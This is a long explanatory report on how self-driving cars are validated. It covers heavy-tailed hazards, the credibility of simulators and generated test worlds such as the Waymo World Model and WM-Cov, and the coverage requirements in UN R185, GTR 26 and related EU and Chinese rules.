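SOTIF is based on the assumption that finding and fixing hazards gradually makes the car safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal author of UL 4600, argued in 2018 that this may fail if dangerous surprises on the road have a "heavy tail", meaning that most of the risk comes from a huge number of different surprises, each extremely rare.

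The following invented example compares two cars that meet dangerous surprises equally often.

| | A few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10 million hours |
| All surprises together | One per 1,000 hours | One per 1,000 hours |
| Kinds found in 100,000 test hours | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
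| Risk remaining after the developers fix them | Almost none | 99% |

In the second case, the developers have found and fixed a hundred hazards, but the car is hardly any safer. To meet the earlier limit of one hazardous behaviour in 5,000 hours, they would have to remove 8,000 of the 10,000 kinds. Finding that many would take about 16 million hours of driving.

The objection is strong against developers who measure progress by the number of hazards they have fixed, but much weaker against the validation target. A 15,000-hour test would produce about 15 dangerous surprises for either car, so both would almost certainly fail. A heavy tail makes the required safety hard to achieve, but a long enough test on representative roads would still reveal the danger.

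Developers also don't need a separate fix for every surprise. A car that slows down for any large object it can't identify can deal with a sofa, a mattress and an escaped horse in the same way, so many rare kinds of situation become one common kind. Koopman himself recommends that cars detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely. This works only if the car detects that the situation is unfamiliar. The robotaxi in low sun doesn't, because its software has confidently recognised an object that isn't there. Making the car more cautious would also cause more needless braking, which is the hazard the developers were trying to reduce.

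Large fleets can encounter more kinds of rare situations than any test programme, but only after release. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours, enough to meet roughly two thirds of the 10,000 rare kinds of situation in the example.

Developers can investigate how heavy the tail is for a particular car by checking whether its incidents repeat. If the same few kinds keep recurring, fixing them should help a great deal. Koopman's objection applies when almost every incident is new, and more fixes of the same sort will then achieve little. Waymo's work-zone incidents are the recurring kind, since the cars made a similar mistake at least 13 times.

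## When does a simulated or generated test count as evidence?

A simulated test counts as evidence for a claim about a real car if the developer can show that the simulator is accurate in the ways that matter to the claim. If a learned model generated the test, the developer also has to show that the model produced the requested situation and that no error in the generated world determined the result.

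### False confidence and false alarms

If a simulator is easier than real driving, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives the developer false confidence. If it is harder, engineers waste time on failures that would not happen on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the "reality gap", the difference between a simulated drive and the corresponding real one.

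How accurate a simulator has to be depends on its use. A crude one may be good enough for finding faults, because engineers can check each fault on a test track, but it may be useless for estimating crashes per hour, because nobody checks the thousands of tests the car passed.

Most of the studies (179 of 235) tried to reduce the gap. The review sorts measurements of it into four kinds: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one kind, and three used all four. A study that compares only images can't show whether better images change a test result. Better images may not affect how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car only just stops in time.

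### How developers argue that a simulator is credible

A manufacturer seeking EU approval based on simulated tests has to show that its simulator is credible. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains how, drawing on guidance from NASA and aviation.

The manufacturer first states what the simulator is for. Its uses range from helping engineers develop and understand the system, which earns no credit towards approval, to replacing physical tests. The more the approval depends on the simulator, and the worse the consequences of an error, the more evidence the manufacturer has to provide.

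It also has to state the simulator's known limits and its validation domain, the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with reality. Suppose the developers of the Norhaven robotaxi have compared simulated and real braking only on dry and wet asphalt at up to 50 km/h. They then have to report a simulated stop on wet leaves as an extrapolation.

Verification checks that the software calculates what its designers intended. For example, calculating the car's motion in smaller time steps should hardly change the result. Validation compares the simulated results with measurements from a track or road. It should use different scenarios from those used to calibrate the simulator, because a simulator will match the data it was adjusted to fit.

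One of the suggested validation methods has a weakness. It is a statistical test that starts from the assumption that the simulator is accurate and asks whether the measurements contradict this:

t = (x̄ − μ₀)√N / s

Suppose the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 20 m, while real stops average 21 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. With four real stops, the t statistic is 1.0, below the 3.18 needed to reject the simulator at the usual 5% level. With 25 stops, it is 2.5, above the required 2.06. The simulator fails only when there are more stops, even though its error is one metre in both cases, so a manufacturer has a reason to test less. Setting a fixed limit on the error removes that incentive.

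Ciuffo and colleagues consider validation insufficient by itself, because it covers a limited range and real data are hard to get. They also ask for records of every version of the simulator and its input data, and for evidence that the staff are qualified. They say staff training should include how to recognise an unrealistic result.

### Spot checks on a manufacturer's predictions

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, has a procedure for accepting simulated tests of crash-avoidance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Under *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), in use from January 2026, the manufacturer first compares its simulator with its own physical tests, then predicts the car's performance across a grid of conditions, such as different speeds and points of impact. Euro NCAP picks cells from the grid at random and repeats those tests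 with a real car.

At least 75% of the spot checks in each group of scenarios must match the simulation within set limits. When a car approaches another from behind, for instance, the impact speeds may differ by up to 1 m/s and the time of emergency braking by up to 0.2 s. These limits are provisional until Euro NCAP has more data.

Random selection is a strength because the manufacturer can't tune the simulator to the cells that Euro NCAP will check. But a few checks are weak evidence. If there are eight, six have to agree, and a simulator that is right in only half of all cells would still reach six or more about 14% of the time.

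The protocol also lets the manufacturer assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated car correctly detects every object within its sensors' field of view. A simulator can therefore pass the procedure without reproducing a camera's mistakes.

### ISO/PAS 34506

On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying a virtual test environment. This environment consists of the simulator, models and tools that testers use to run a virtual test. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard assesses the environment's performance, development process and use. The EU guidance suggests what evidence might be relevant to each.

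| Level of qualification | Question for the assessor | Relevant evidence in the EU guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do the results match physical tests? | Comparisons with track data, a stated validation domain |
| Development process | Did the makers build and change it in a controlled way? | Version records, verification, sources of input data |
| Use | Do testers use it for suitable purposes and within its limits? | Stated purpose, instructions, staff training |

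All three matter, because even an environment that closely matches track tests can give worthless results if someone runs it outside its validated range or with an untested update.

The standard grew out of research funded by Transport Canada. Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada and Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick led the work on the standard. Their earlier paper with colleagues, *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, used physical track tests to check an approach based on the operational design domain and the purpose of the test. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under UN R185, the new UN regulation on automated driving, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

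The scope published by ISO (2026) includes open-loop tests, in which the software processes a fixed input such as a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. It excludes assessing individual models, such as those of a camera or the vehicle's dynamics, and assessing the driving system itself. A developer with a qualified environment therefore needs separate evidence that the simulated camera behaves like the real one.

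### The same drives in simulation and in reality

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how often simulated and physical tests disagree. They drove a small-scale car around obstacles on indoor tracks, then repeated the drives in a simulator with digital copies of the car and tracks. The car had a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light.

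The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The other was modular, with one program that found obstacles by lidar and another that planned a path around them. The researchers also used two hybrid set-ups, in which the real car moved around the real track. In one, the car received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called "mixed reality", the researchers inserted simulated objects into the car's real sensor data.

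A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
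| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but never in the same row. All five simulated failures were therefore false alarms, and the simulator missed all seven real ones.

To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in both reality and simulation, so the failures had come from perception. Euro NCAP's assumption of perfect perception would hide this kind of failure.

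The simulator also reproduced some of the car's motion badly. For the same steering commands, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But the simulated and real results agreed once the planner had the obstacles' positions. A large measured error may therefore affect test results less than a difference in the images that is harder to quantify.

The test used a small car in a room, so its numbers don't apply to commercial developers' simulators. It also had too few runs to show that mixed reality is as reliable as its perfect match suggests. Even a system that fails half the time will have exactly four failures in eight runs only about 27% of the time.

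### What changes when a learned model makes the world

Engineers build a conventional simulator from separate models of the road, traffic, tyres and sensors. If a tester sets the rainfall to 5 mm/h, the simulator uses that value, even if it gets the effects of rain wrong. A world generator instead learns from recordings how scenes look and change, then generates each moment from the previous ones and the car's actions. This makes the usual credibility argument harder in several ways.

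- The generator may not do what the tester asked. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night can produce a daytime scene without pedestrians.
- Errors in the generated world, known as artefacts, can cause a crash. If a truck appears out of nowhere, the crash says nothing about the car.
- The validation domain is hard to define. Engineers can state the speeds and surfaces for which they have checked a tyre model, but a network that has learned from millions of videos has no comparable list of conditions.
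- Recordings are of limited use for validation. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned simulator can match a recorded drive and still be wrong once the car does something different, such as braking earlier. No recording shows how the other drivers would have reacted.

ISO's exclusion of individual models is also hard to apply when one network generates the road, the traffic and the sensor data, because an assessor can't easily separate the environment from the models inside it. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that he looks forward to the standard developing further "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

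There is no agreed way to measure the quality of generated scenarios. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that all the earlier reviews they examined named validation as a major challenge and cited a lack of standard metrics.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world generator for testing its robotaxis. The Waymo World Model is an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. Engineers can control it in three ways:

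- Through driving actions, they can change what the car does in a recorded drive, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- Through the scene layout, they can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Through written instructions, they can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene.

The model generates both camera images and lidar data. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

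Waymo says the model lets it explore situations "that were never directly observed by our fleet", such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Genie 3 learned about such things from a huge and varied set of videos, and Waymo then trained the model further to turn this knowledge into lidar data.

This ability helps fill the gaps in recorded traffic, but it also makes validation difficult. If no Waymo car has met an elephant, the fleet has no lidar recording to compare with the generated one. The model has to infer the lidar data from what it has learned about other objects. It may do this well, because lidar mainly records shape and distance. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but gives no figures on how closely the generated data match real measurements.

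Some indirect tests are possible. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking whether generated camera and lidar data agree, whether scenes stay consistent over time and whether other road users react plausibly. But the camera and lidar data could agree and both be wrong. A stronger test would be to exclude from the training data one kind of rare event that the fleet has recorded, such as a sofa on the road, and then compare the generated version with the recording. Waymo could also mount a dashcam on one of its cars, convert the video and compare the result with the car's own lidar data. Good results would support using the model for similar events, but applying them to a tornado would still be extrapolation.

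### Counting generated tests

*WM-Cov* presents a method for deciding which generated tests to count and when to stop testing. Its developers work at the Harbin Institute of Technology, the carmaker Changan and the University of Niš in Serbia. The method sorts and counts what the world generator produces, without changing the generator itself.

A conventional concrete scenario is fixed, but a generated world reacts to the car, so two driving systems can meet different situations after the same start. *WM-Cov* therefore treats a scenario as a family:

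F(q) = {m, ρ, x₀, e, π, p, Z}

Here q is the purpose of the test, such as testing an unprotected left turn. The family consists of the map m, the route ρ, the starting state x₀, the environment e, the rules π by which other road users respond, the written prompt p, and a distribution Z of random variations. Each run produces one "trace", a record of what happened with a particular driving system. A developer who changes the system has to generate new runs from the same family.

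The method then compares the bins the tester requested (Ω_req), those that appeared in the runs (Ω_real), and those supported by valid evidence (Ω_valid).

requested-to-realised coverage = |Ω_real ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|

realised-to-valid coverage = |Ω_valid| / |Ω_real|

valid coverage = |Ω_valid ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|

Suppose the Norhaven testers request ten bins. The generator produces eight of them (80%) and two that nobody requested. Six of these ten realised bins (60%) have valid evidence. Five of those six were requested, so the testers have valid evidence for 50% of the bins they requested. If they had counted only their prompts, they would have reported 100%.

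To decide what is valid, reviewers or automatic rules give each run a label.

| Label | Meaning | Counts as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | The driving system failed in a plausible situation that testers can replay | Yes |
| Valid safety-critical | A plausible and dangerous event without a confirmed failure | Yes |
| Valid safe | A plausible event without danger | Yes, for coverage |
| Duplicate failure | A failure pattern that the tests have already found | Once |
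| Conditioning failure | The requested condition did not appear | No |
| Artefact or invalid | An error in the generator, simulator, map or vehicle dynamics caused the outcome | No |

Testers may stop after n runs if three quantities are small enough:

ΔC_valid(n, w) < ε_c

ΔF_valid(n, w) < ε_f

width of the interval for p_fail(n) < ε_p

The tester sets limits ε on three quantities: the growth in valid coverage over the last w runs, the number of new kinds of valid failure in those runs, and the uncertainty in the estimated probability of a failure or dangerous event. The share of artefacts also has to stay below a threshold, and every required bin must have evidence.

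### What happened when the researchers applied it

The researchers tried the method on DriveArena, a platform that combines simulated traffic with generated camera images. They requested 360 drives, using two driving systems, two durations and six prompts, such as rain at night or a closed lane. Of these drives, 304 (84%) were fully realised and 56 only partly.

Longer drives were fully realised less often: 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds, compared with 174 of 180 at 5 seconds. In one group of 15 drives, one of the driving systems never responded, so treating those drives as safety tests would have been a mistake. On a second set of routes, 74 of 80 drives were fully realised.

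These figures count drives with a complete record. The paper does not report whether the images showed the requested rain, fog or cyclists, so the 84% does not measure how well the generator followed its prompts.

A second experiment used 1,219 events from TeraSim, the traffic simulator used to find unknown hazards. The researchers classed 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid safety-critical events and 690 (57%) as artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the digital map. Counting the artefacts would have more than doubled the apparent evidence.

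The researchers then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events. *WM-Cov* scores each candidate higher for risk, realism and the coverage it adds, and lower if it resembles events already chosen or is likely to be an artefact. The other methods in the table use one criterion or none.

| Selection method | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
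| Coverage only | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| Realism only | 0.150 | 100 | 0 |
| *WM-Cov* | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone was hardly better than choosing at random. This is a strong reason not to use a coverage target with an unchecked generator, because strange, broken events can fill coverage bins just as well as sound ones.

Selecting by risk or by realism alone also avoided every artefact and found one more valid failure than *WM-Cov*. The advantage of *WM-Cov* over these methods is its broader coverage, though random selection covered slightly more.

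In a third experiment, the researchers built a collection of events with more misleading cases. Selecting by risk alone picked 25 artefacts and 61 valid failures, while *WM-Cov* picked no artefacts and 76 valid failures. When the researchers raised the share of artefact-like events from 10% to 55%, selecting by risk picked an average of 67 artefacts out of 100, and *WM-Cov* still picked none.

### How much do these results show?

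The zero artefact counts are less impressive than they look. The score penalises events that the method has already marked as likely artefacts, and the researchers then count artefacts using labels from the same process. A selector with access to the labels should avoid the labelled artefacts. The experiments show that the selection works if the labels are right.

To check the labels, the researchers reviewed a sample of 141 events. The two sets of labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.281, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were about which failures were duplicates. Agreement on artefacts was perfect, which is encouraging, but the researchers were checking their own scheme, so people who had no part in designing it should repeat the review.

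The disagreement about duplicates affects the main result, because the 99 valid failures may include many repeats. The TeraSim events contain only two types of collision, with a pedestrian or with a vehicle. There are 230 collisions and also 230 valid failures, so apparently every collision was labelled valid and the only artefacts were among the hard-braking events. If so, the experiment hardly tested whether the method can recognise a false collision, which is the error a safety engineer would worry about most.

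The stopping rule also needs caution. In the demonstration, *WM-Cov* stopped after 66 runs and coverage-only selection after 109, but the rule used there had no condition on the uncertainty of the failure probability. Even if 66 randomly chosen runs had all been free of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5%, by the formula used earlier for death-free miles. A pause in new discoveries is also weak evidence, because a kind of failure that appears in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in the next 20.

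The researchers write that their evidence "does not set a universal run count or establish safety sufficiency", and they describe the artefact test as synthetic. Their method of recording requested, realised and valid coverage separately is still useful, because it exposes errors that a single percentage would hide.

### Does a plausible world match the real one?

*WM-Cov* calls an event "valid" if it is plausible and no artefact caused it, without requiring any comparison with a physical test. In the model-car experiment, the camera network left the simulated track five times while avoiding an obstacle. Nothing about these failures looks implausible, so a reviewer would probably have labelled all five valid, although the real car never failed on that course. The reviewer would probably also have labelled the modular system's eight simulated successes as valid safe runs, although the real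 car failed half the time.

A developer needs labels to remove broken runs, and also needs physical tests, because only those can show whether the remaining runs predict what a real car does.

Failures in a generated world are much easier to check on a track than passes. If a car crashes in a generated world, engineers can rebuild the situation on a track, perhaps using a dummy for an obstacle such as an elephant. If the real car makes the same mistake, they have found a real fault, so a world generator can already be useful for finding faults even if it is poor in other respects.

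A pass in simulation gives engineers nothing specific to investigate, and there are far too many passes to repeat on a track. Before counting them in a safety case, a developer has to compare a random sample with physical tests, as Euro NCAP does, and limit the claim to the conditions the sample represents. Developers can't make this comparison for a tornado because they can't run the physical test.

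## What do regulators require of a coverage argument?

Under the UN rules approved in June 2026, a manufacturer must choose a way to measure coverage, set a target, justify both and show that its tests reach the target. The rules don't set a percentage. In countries that approve cars before sale, an assessor decides whether the manufacturer's choices are good enough, but elsewhere the manufacturer may be the only judge.

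### One set of requirements under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that writes common vehicle rules, approved UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements are largely the same, but WP.29 wrote two documents because countries regulate car sales differently. EU authorities must test and approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

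R185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, and the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation's text. A member that finds it cannot must explain why in writing.

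R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a wait of "roughly one month", which does not fit this procedure. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU will probably then add R185 to its approval rules, and manufacturers will need approval under it to sell cars with level 3 automation or higher there.

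### Few fixed tests

Both documents require a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the automated driving system (ADS). Assessors audit these procedures. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads, record safety data in the car, and monitor and report on the system's performance in service. The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

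According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This makes coverage important, because if the regulator doesn't prescribe most of the tests, someone has to check that the manufacturer hasn't left out the difficult ones.

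### The coverage provisions

The table follows the list in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the rules.

| Provision of R185 | Who has to act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 | Manufacturer | Describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for nominal, critical and failure situations |
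| 7.3.2.14 | Manufacturer | Describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, including some that need a fallback response |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | Manufacturer | Explain how the selection gives reasonable coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) and its boundaries, with the method, metrics and targets |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | Assessor | Check that the evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions where the car will operate |
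| 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessor | Check that the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests supports the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessor | Check the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance |
| Annex 7, section 2.2 | Both | Definition of coverage |

Section numbers in GTR 26 are two lower than in R185, so paragraph 7.3.1.3 of R185 corresponds to 5.3.1.3 in GTR 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

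**Identifying scenarios.** A nominal situation is normal driving. A critical one needs prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe, for example when a child runs out from behind a van. In a failure situation, a fault such as a failed sensor prevents the automated driving system from driving properly. The manufacturer must find scenarios using data, expert knowledge and random variation. Requiring all three is sensible, because recordings of human driving miss situations dangerous only for a machine.

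The manufacturer must explain how it selected test scenarios from those it found and how it explored their parameter ranges. For the invented Norhaven robotaxi, the selection would need to include a power cut that puts out the street lights, because the car then has to stop driving.

The safety case has to include the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". A manufacturer therefore can't just report that it ran a million simulations, but it can still choose an easy metric. In the earlier cut-in example, ten tests covered all 23 single bins but only 1.25% of the full combinations, so a target of 100% could be trivial or nearly impossible to meet, depending on the metric. The assessor can at least see which metric the manufacturer chose, because the safety case has to name it.

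**Foreseeable conditions.** According to Foretellix, paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) concerns "foreseeable operating conditions and events" wherever the car is meant to drive, even at the edge of its ODD or outside it. This goes further than covering the ODD. Wet leaves are missing from the Norhaven rules but are foreseeable there in October, so under this wording an assessor could reject the safety case for omitting them. The robotaxi would also need tests in rain above its 7.6 mm/h limit, to show that it detects this and stops driving.

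**Combined coverage.** Suppose the Norhaven developers have a list of 200 bins. Their simulations cover 180, their track tests 30 and their road tests 60. The simulations also cover all the track bins and 50 of the road bins, so the three kinds of test together cover 190 bins, or 95%. But the physical tests cover at most 80 of the simulated bins, so at least 100 bins, half the list, depend on simulation alone. An assessor therefore needs to know the overlaps as well as the total, and needs evidence that the simulator is accurate for the bins that only it covers. ISO/PAS 34506, the new standard for qualifying virtual test environments, could help provide that evidence.

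A proposal submitted to WP.29 two weeks before the vote would add a requirement to GTR 26 to document the scope and limits of every simulation toolchain (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An assessor could use that record to check whether any of the 100 bins lie outside the simulator's limits.

Annex 7 defines coverage as the degree to which scenarios include enough driving situations to validate the relevant requirements. It adds that coverage "can be measured" on both the input scenarios and the abilities and performance that the car demonstrates. The two measurements can differ because a cut-in written into the test file may never happen, for instance if the ego vehicle slows down too early. The word "can" permits manufacturers to measure both but doesn't oblige them to, although Foretellix interprets the definition as requiring both.

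Mileage alone does not seem to satisfy R185's coverage requirements. Foretellix also makes the stronger claim that under R185 "miles driven is not evidence", but none of the provisions it quotes excludes mileage, and road driving is one of the three required kinds of test.

### What binds and what only guides

Section 7 sets requirements for the manufacturer, and section 8 governs the assessment. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements that no assessment provision covers and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Its options for WP.29 are to keep section 8, align it with the rest, simplify it or remove it. The choice could affect coverage considerably, because the provisions on combined coverage and on foreseeable conditions are both in section 8.

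A separate, non-binding guidance document explains how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed introduction to it, which would state that the guidance neither limits nor adds to the requirements and that its examples are not compulsory.

In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the one on combined coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could judge coverage on four items and the ways they depend on each other:

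- the operating environment
- behavioural competencies
- types of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

According to a footnote, no single item is enough to document coverage robustly. The dependencies between items are the most demanding part. The Norhaven robotaxi might have driven in rain, given way to ambulances, dealt with cut-ins and obeyed every priority rule, yet never have given way to an ambulance in the rain. With 30 environments, 20 competencies, ten types of scenario and 15 rules, there are 90,000 combinations. Someone has to decide which ones matter, and the manufacturer will usually be the first to do so.

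SAE International proposed a check on that decision, also in April. Under the proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an assessor could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them under an agreed protocol. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of tests the manufacturer had already run. This seems the most useful of the proposals for finding omissions, because someone other than the manufacturer would look for them.

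Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets them choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, based on the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims. They may run these tests in simulation if the simulator is suitable.

The guidance is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles sent it to WP.29's session of 16–20 November 2026 as an informal paper, and WP.29 could vote on it in March 2027. If both timetables hold, R185 will take effect about two months before WP.29 adopts the guidance that explains it.

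### More specific rules in the EU and China

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which applies to fully automated vehicles, gives manufacturers less freedom over what to test. Both manufacturers and authorities must use the parameters it sets for the relevant traffic scenarios. It also sets criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers those scenarios and whether the test results are sound. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on generating scenarios and measuring their coverage.

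Using the same scenarios for every car makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out something obvious, and lets an authority compare cars. These scenarios are only a minimum, since a car could pass all of them and still fail on wet leaves. The manufacturer therefore also needs a coverage argument for everything the scenarios leave out.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses and trucks with level 3 or level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. China's delegate told the UN working party that it was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

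Some of these details are precise enough for an assessor to check with a pass-or-fail test. If the person in a level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside, and must switch on its hazard lights. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. After the stop, the system must stay off until someone restarts the vehicle. These requirements specify what the car must do when it stops, but the manufacturer must also show that it has tested enough of the situations in which the car needs to stop.

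Developers can also follow voluntary standards. UL 4600, the US standard for safety cases, helps them structure the argument, and ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of safe automated driving systems. Neither replaces approval under R185. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, asked NHTSA to treat compliance with established international standards as compliance with the matching parts of the GTR. That could avoid duplicate paperwork, but it would not settle how much coverage is enough.

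### How much coverage is "reasonable"?

The Alliance supports the GTR as a whole but objects to its vague terms. It points out that the draft required manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are enough or how to measure foreseeability. It argues that this creates "an infinite test space", because a manufacturer can never know that it has finished testing.

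The case for leaving the threshold open is that systems and places differ. A shuttle on a fixed route and a robotaxi in a large city need different scenario lists, so the same coverage percentage would mean different things. Under the proposed introduction to the guidance, each safety case is tailored to its system and domain and judged on its own merits. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), whose members license drivers and register vehicles, also prefers rules about what a car must achieve over rules about how to build it.

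A coverage threshold is difficult to write because a fixed percentage would mean little unless the regulator also prescribed how to count, including the bins and exclusions. The Alliance wants clear benchmarks, but it also wants manufacturers to choose their own methods, and it calls the GTR's rules on simulation "extremely prescriptive".

The experiments described earlier also don't support any particular threshold. The Alliance quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". Leaving the threshold open is therefore defensible for now, but only where an independent assessor can reject a weak target.

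Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, similarly calls the comparison with a competent and careful human driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. The Alliance agrees that nobody can yet quantify this benchmark. For now, it would rely on the principle that the car must be free from unreasonable risk, although unreasonable risk is not much easier to measure.

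### Who checks the manufacturer's answer?

In the United States, nobody outside the company has to approve a safety case before cars go on sale. Consumer Reports warns that if NHTSA adopted safety cases without independent assessment, they would become a documentation exercise and manufacturers alone would decide whether their cars were safe enough. AAMVA wants independent reviewers and public summaries of safety cases.

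The Alliance opposes review before deployment. It argues that NHTSA has no legal power to approve cars in advance and that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR proposes. It prefers audits of documents and enforcement once cars are on the road. The draft GTR called for an independent review, but the Alliance says the draft did not specify the reviewers' qualifications or whether they had to come from outside the company. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation.

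An internal reviewer can catch errors and has easier access to confidential data. But a reviewer who works for the manufacturer may share its assumptions about what belongs on the list, and those assumptions are the weakest part of a coverage argument. The concern about assessors' capacity is more serious, and it also applies to countries with advance approval. An assessor who lacks the time or skill to examine the bins can only check that the documents are complete.

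NHTSA is now revising its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 the agency opened a year-long consultation about possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, behavioural competencies and test methods.

### Reporting after approval

Cars in service will meet situations that the tests missed. The draft GTR therefore required manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events, to follow up with reports on these and other significant events, and to report periodically on wider trends.

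The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about how much to report. The Alliance objects that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump can damage a sensor and lead to a tow. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including whether the car was outside its ODD, whether a remote operator was involved and how far the fleet had driven. The distance is needed to calculate a crash rate. Knowing whether the car was outside its ODD would help explain what a test programme had missed, because a crash inside the ODD suggests missing or failed tests, while one outside it suggests that the car did not recognise the boundary.

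Near misses could reveal gaps sooner than crashes because they are more common. A European Commission paper tested possible warning signs on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. High scores are not surprising if the data include the last moments before impact, when the distance is bound to be short. A useful warning sign would also have to work earlier, and for cars driven by software.

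Manufacturers could also learn from each other's incidents. The UN working party has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, with a first meeting planned for 17 December 2026. If one company reports that its cars misread wet leaves, an assessor could ask every other applicant whether it has tested for wet leaves.

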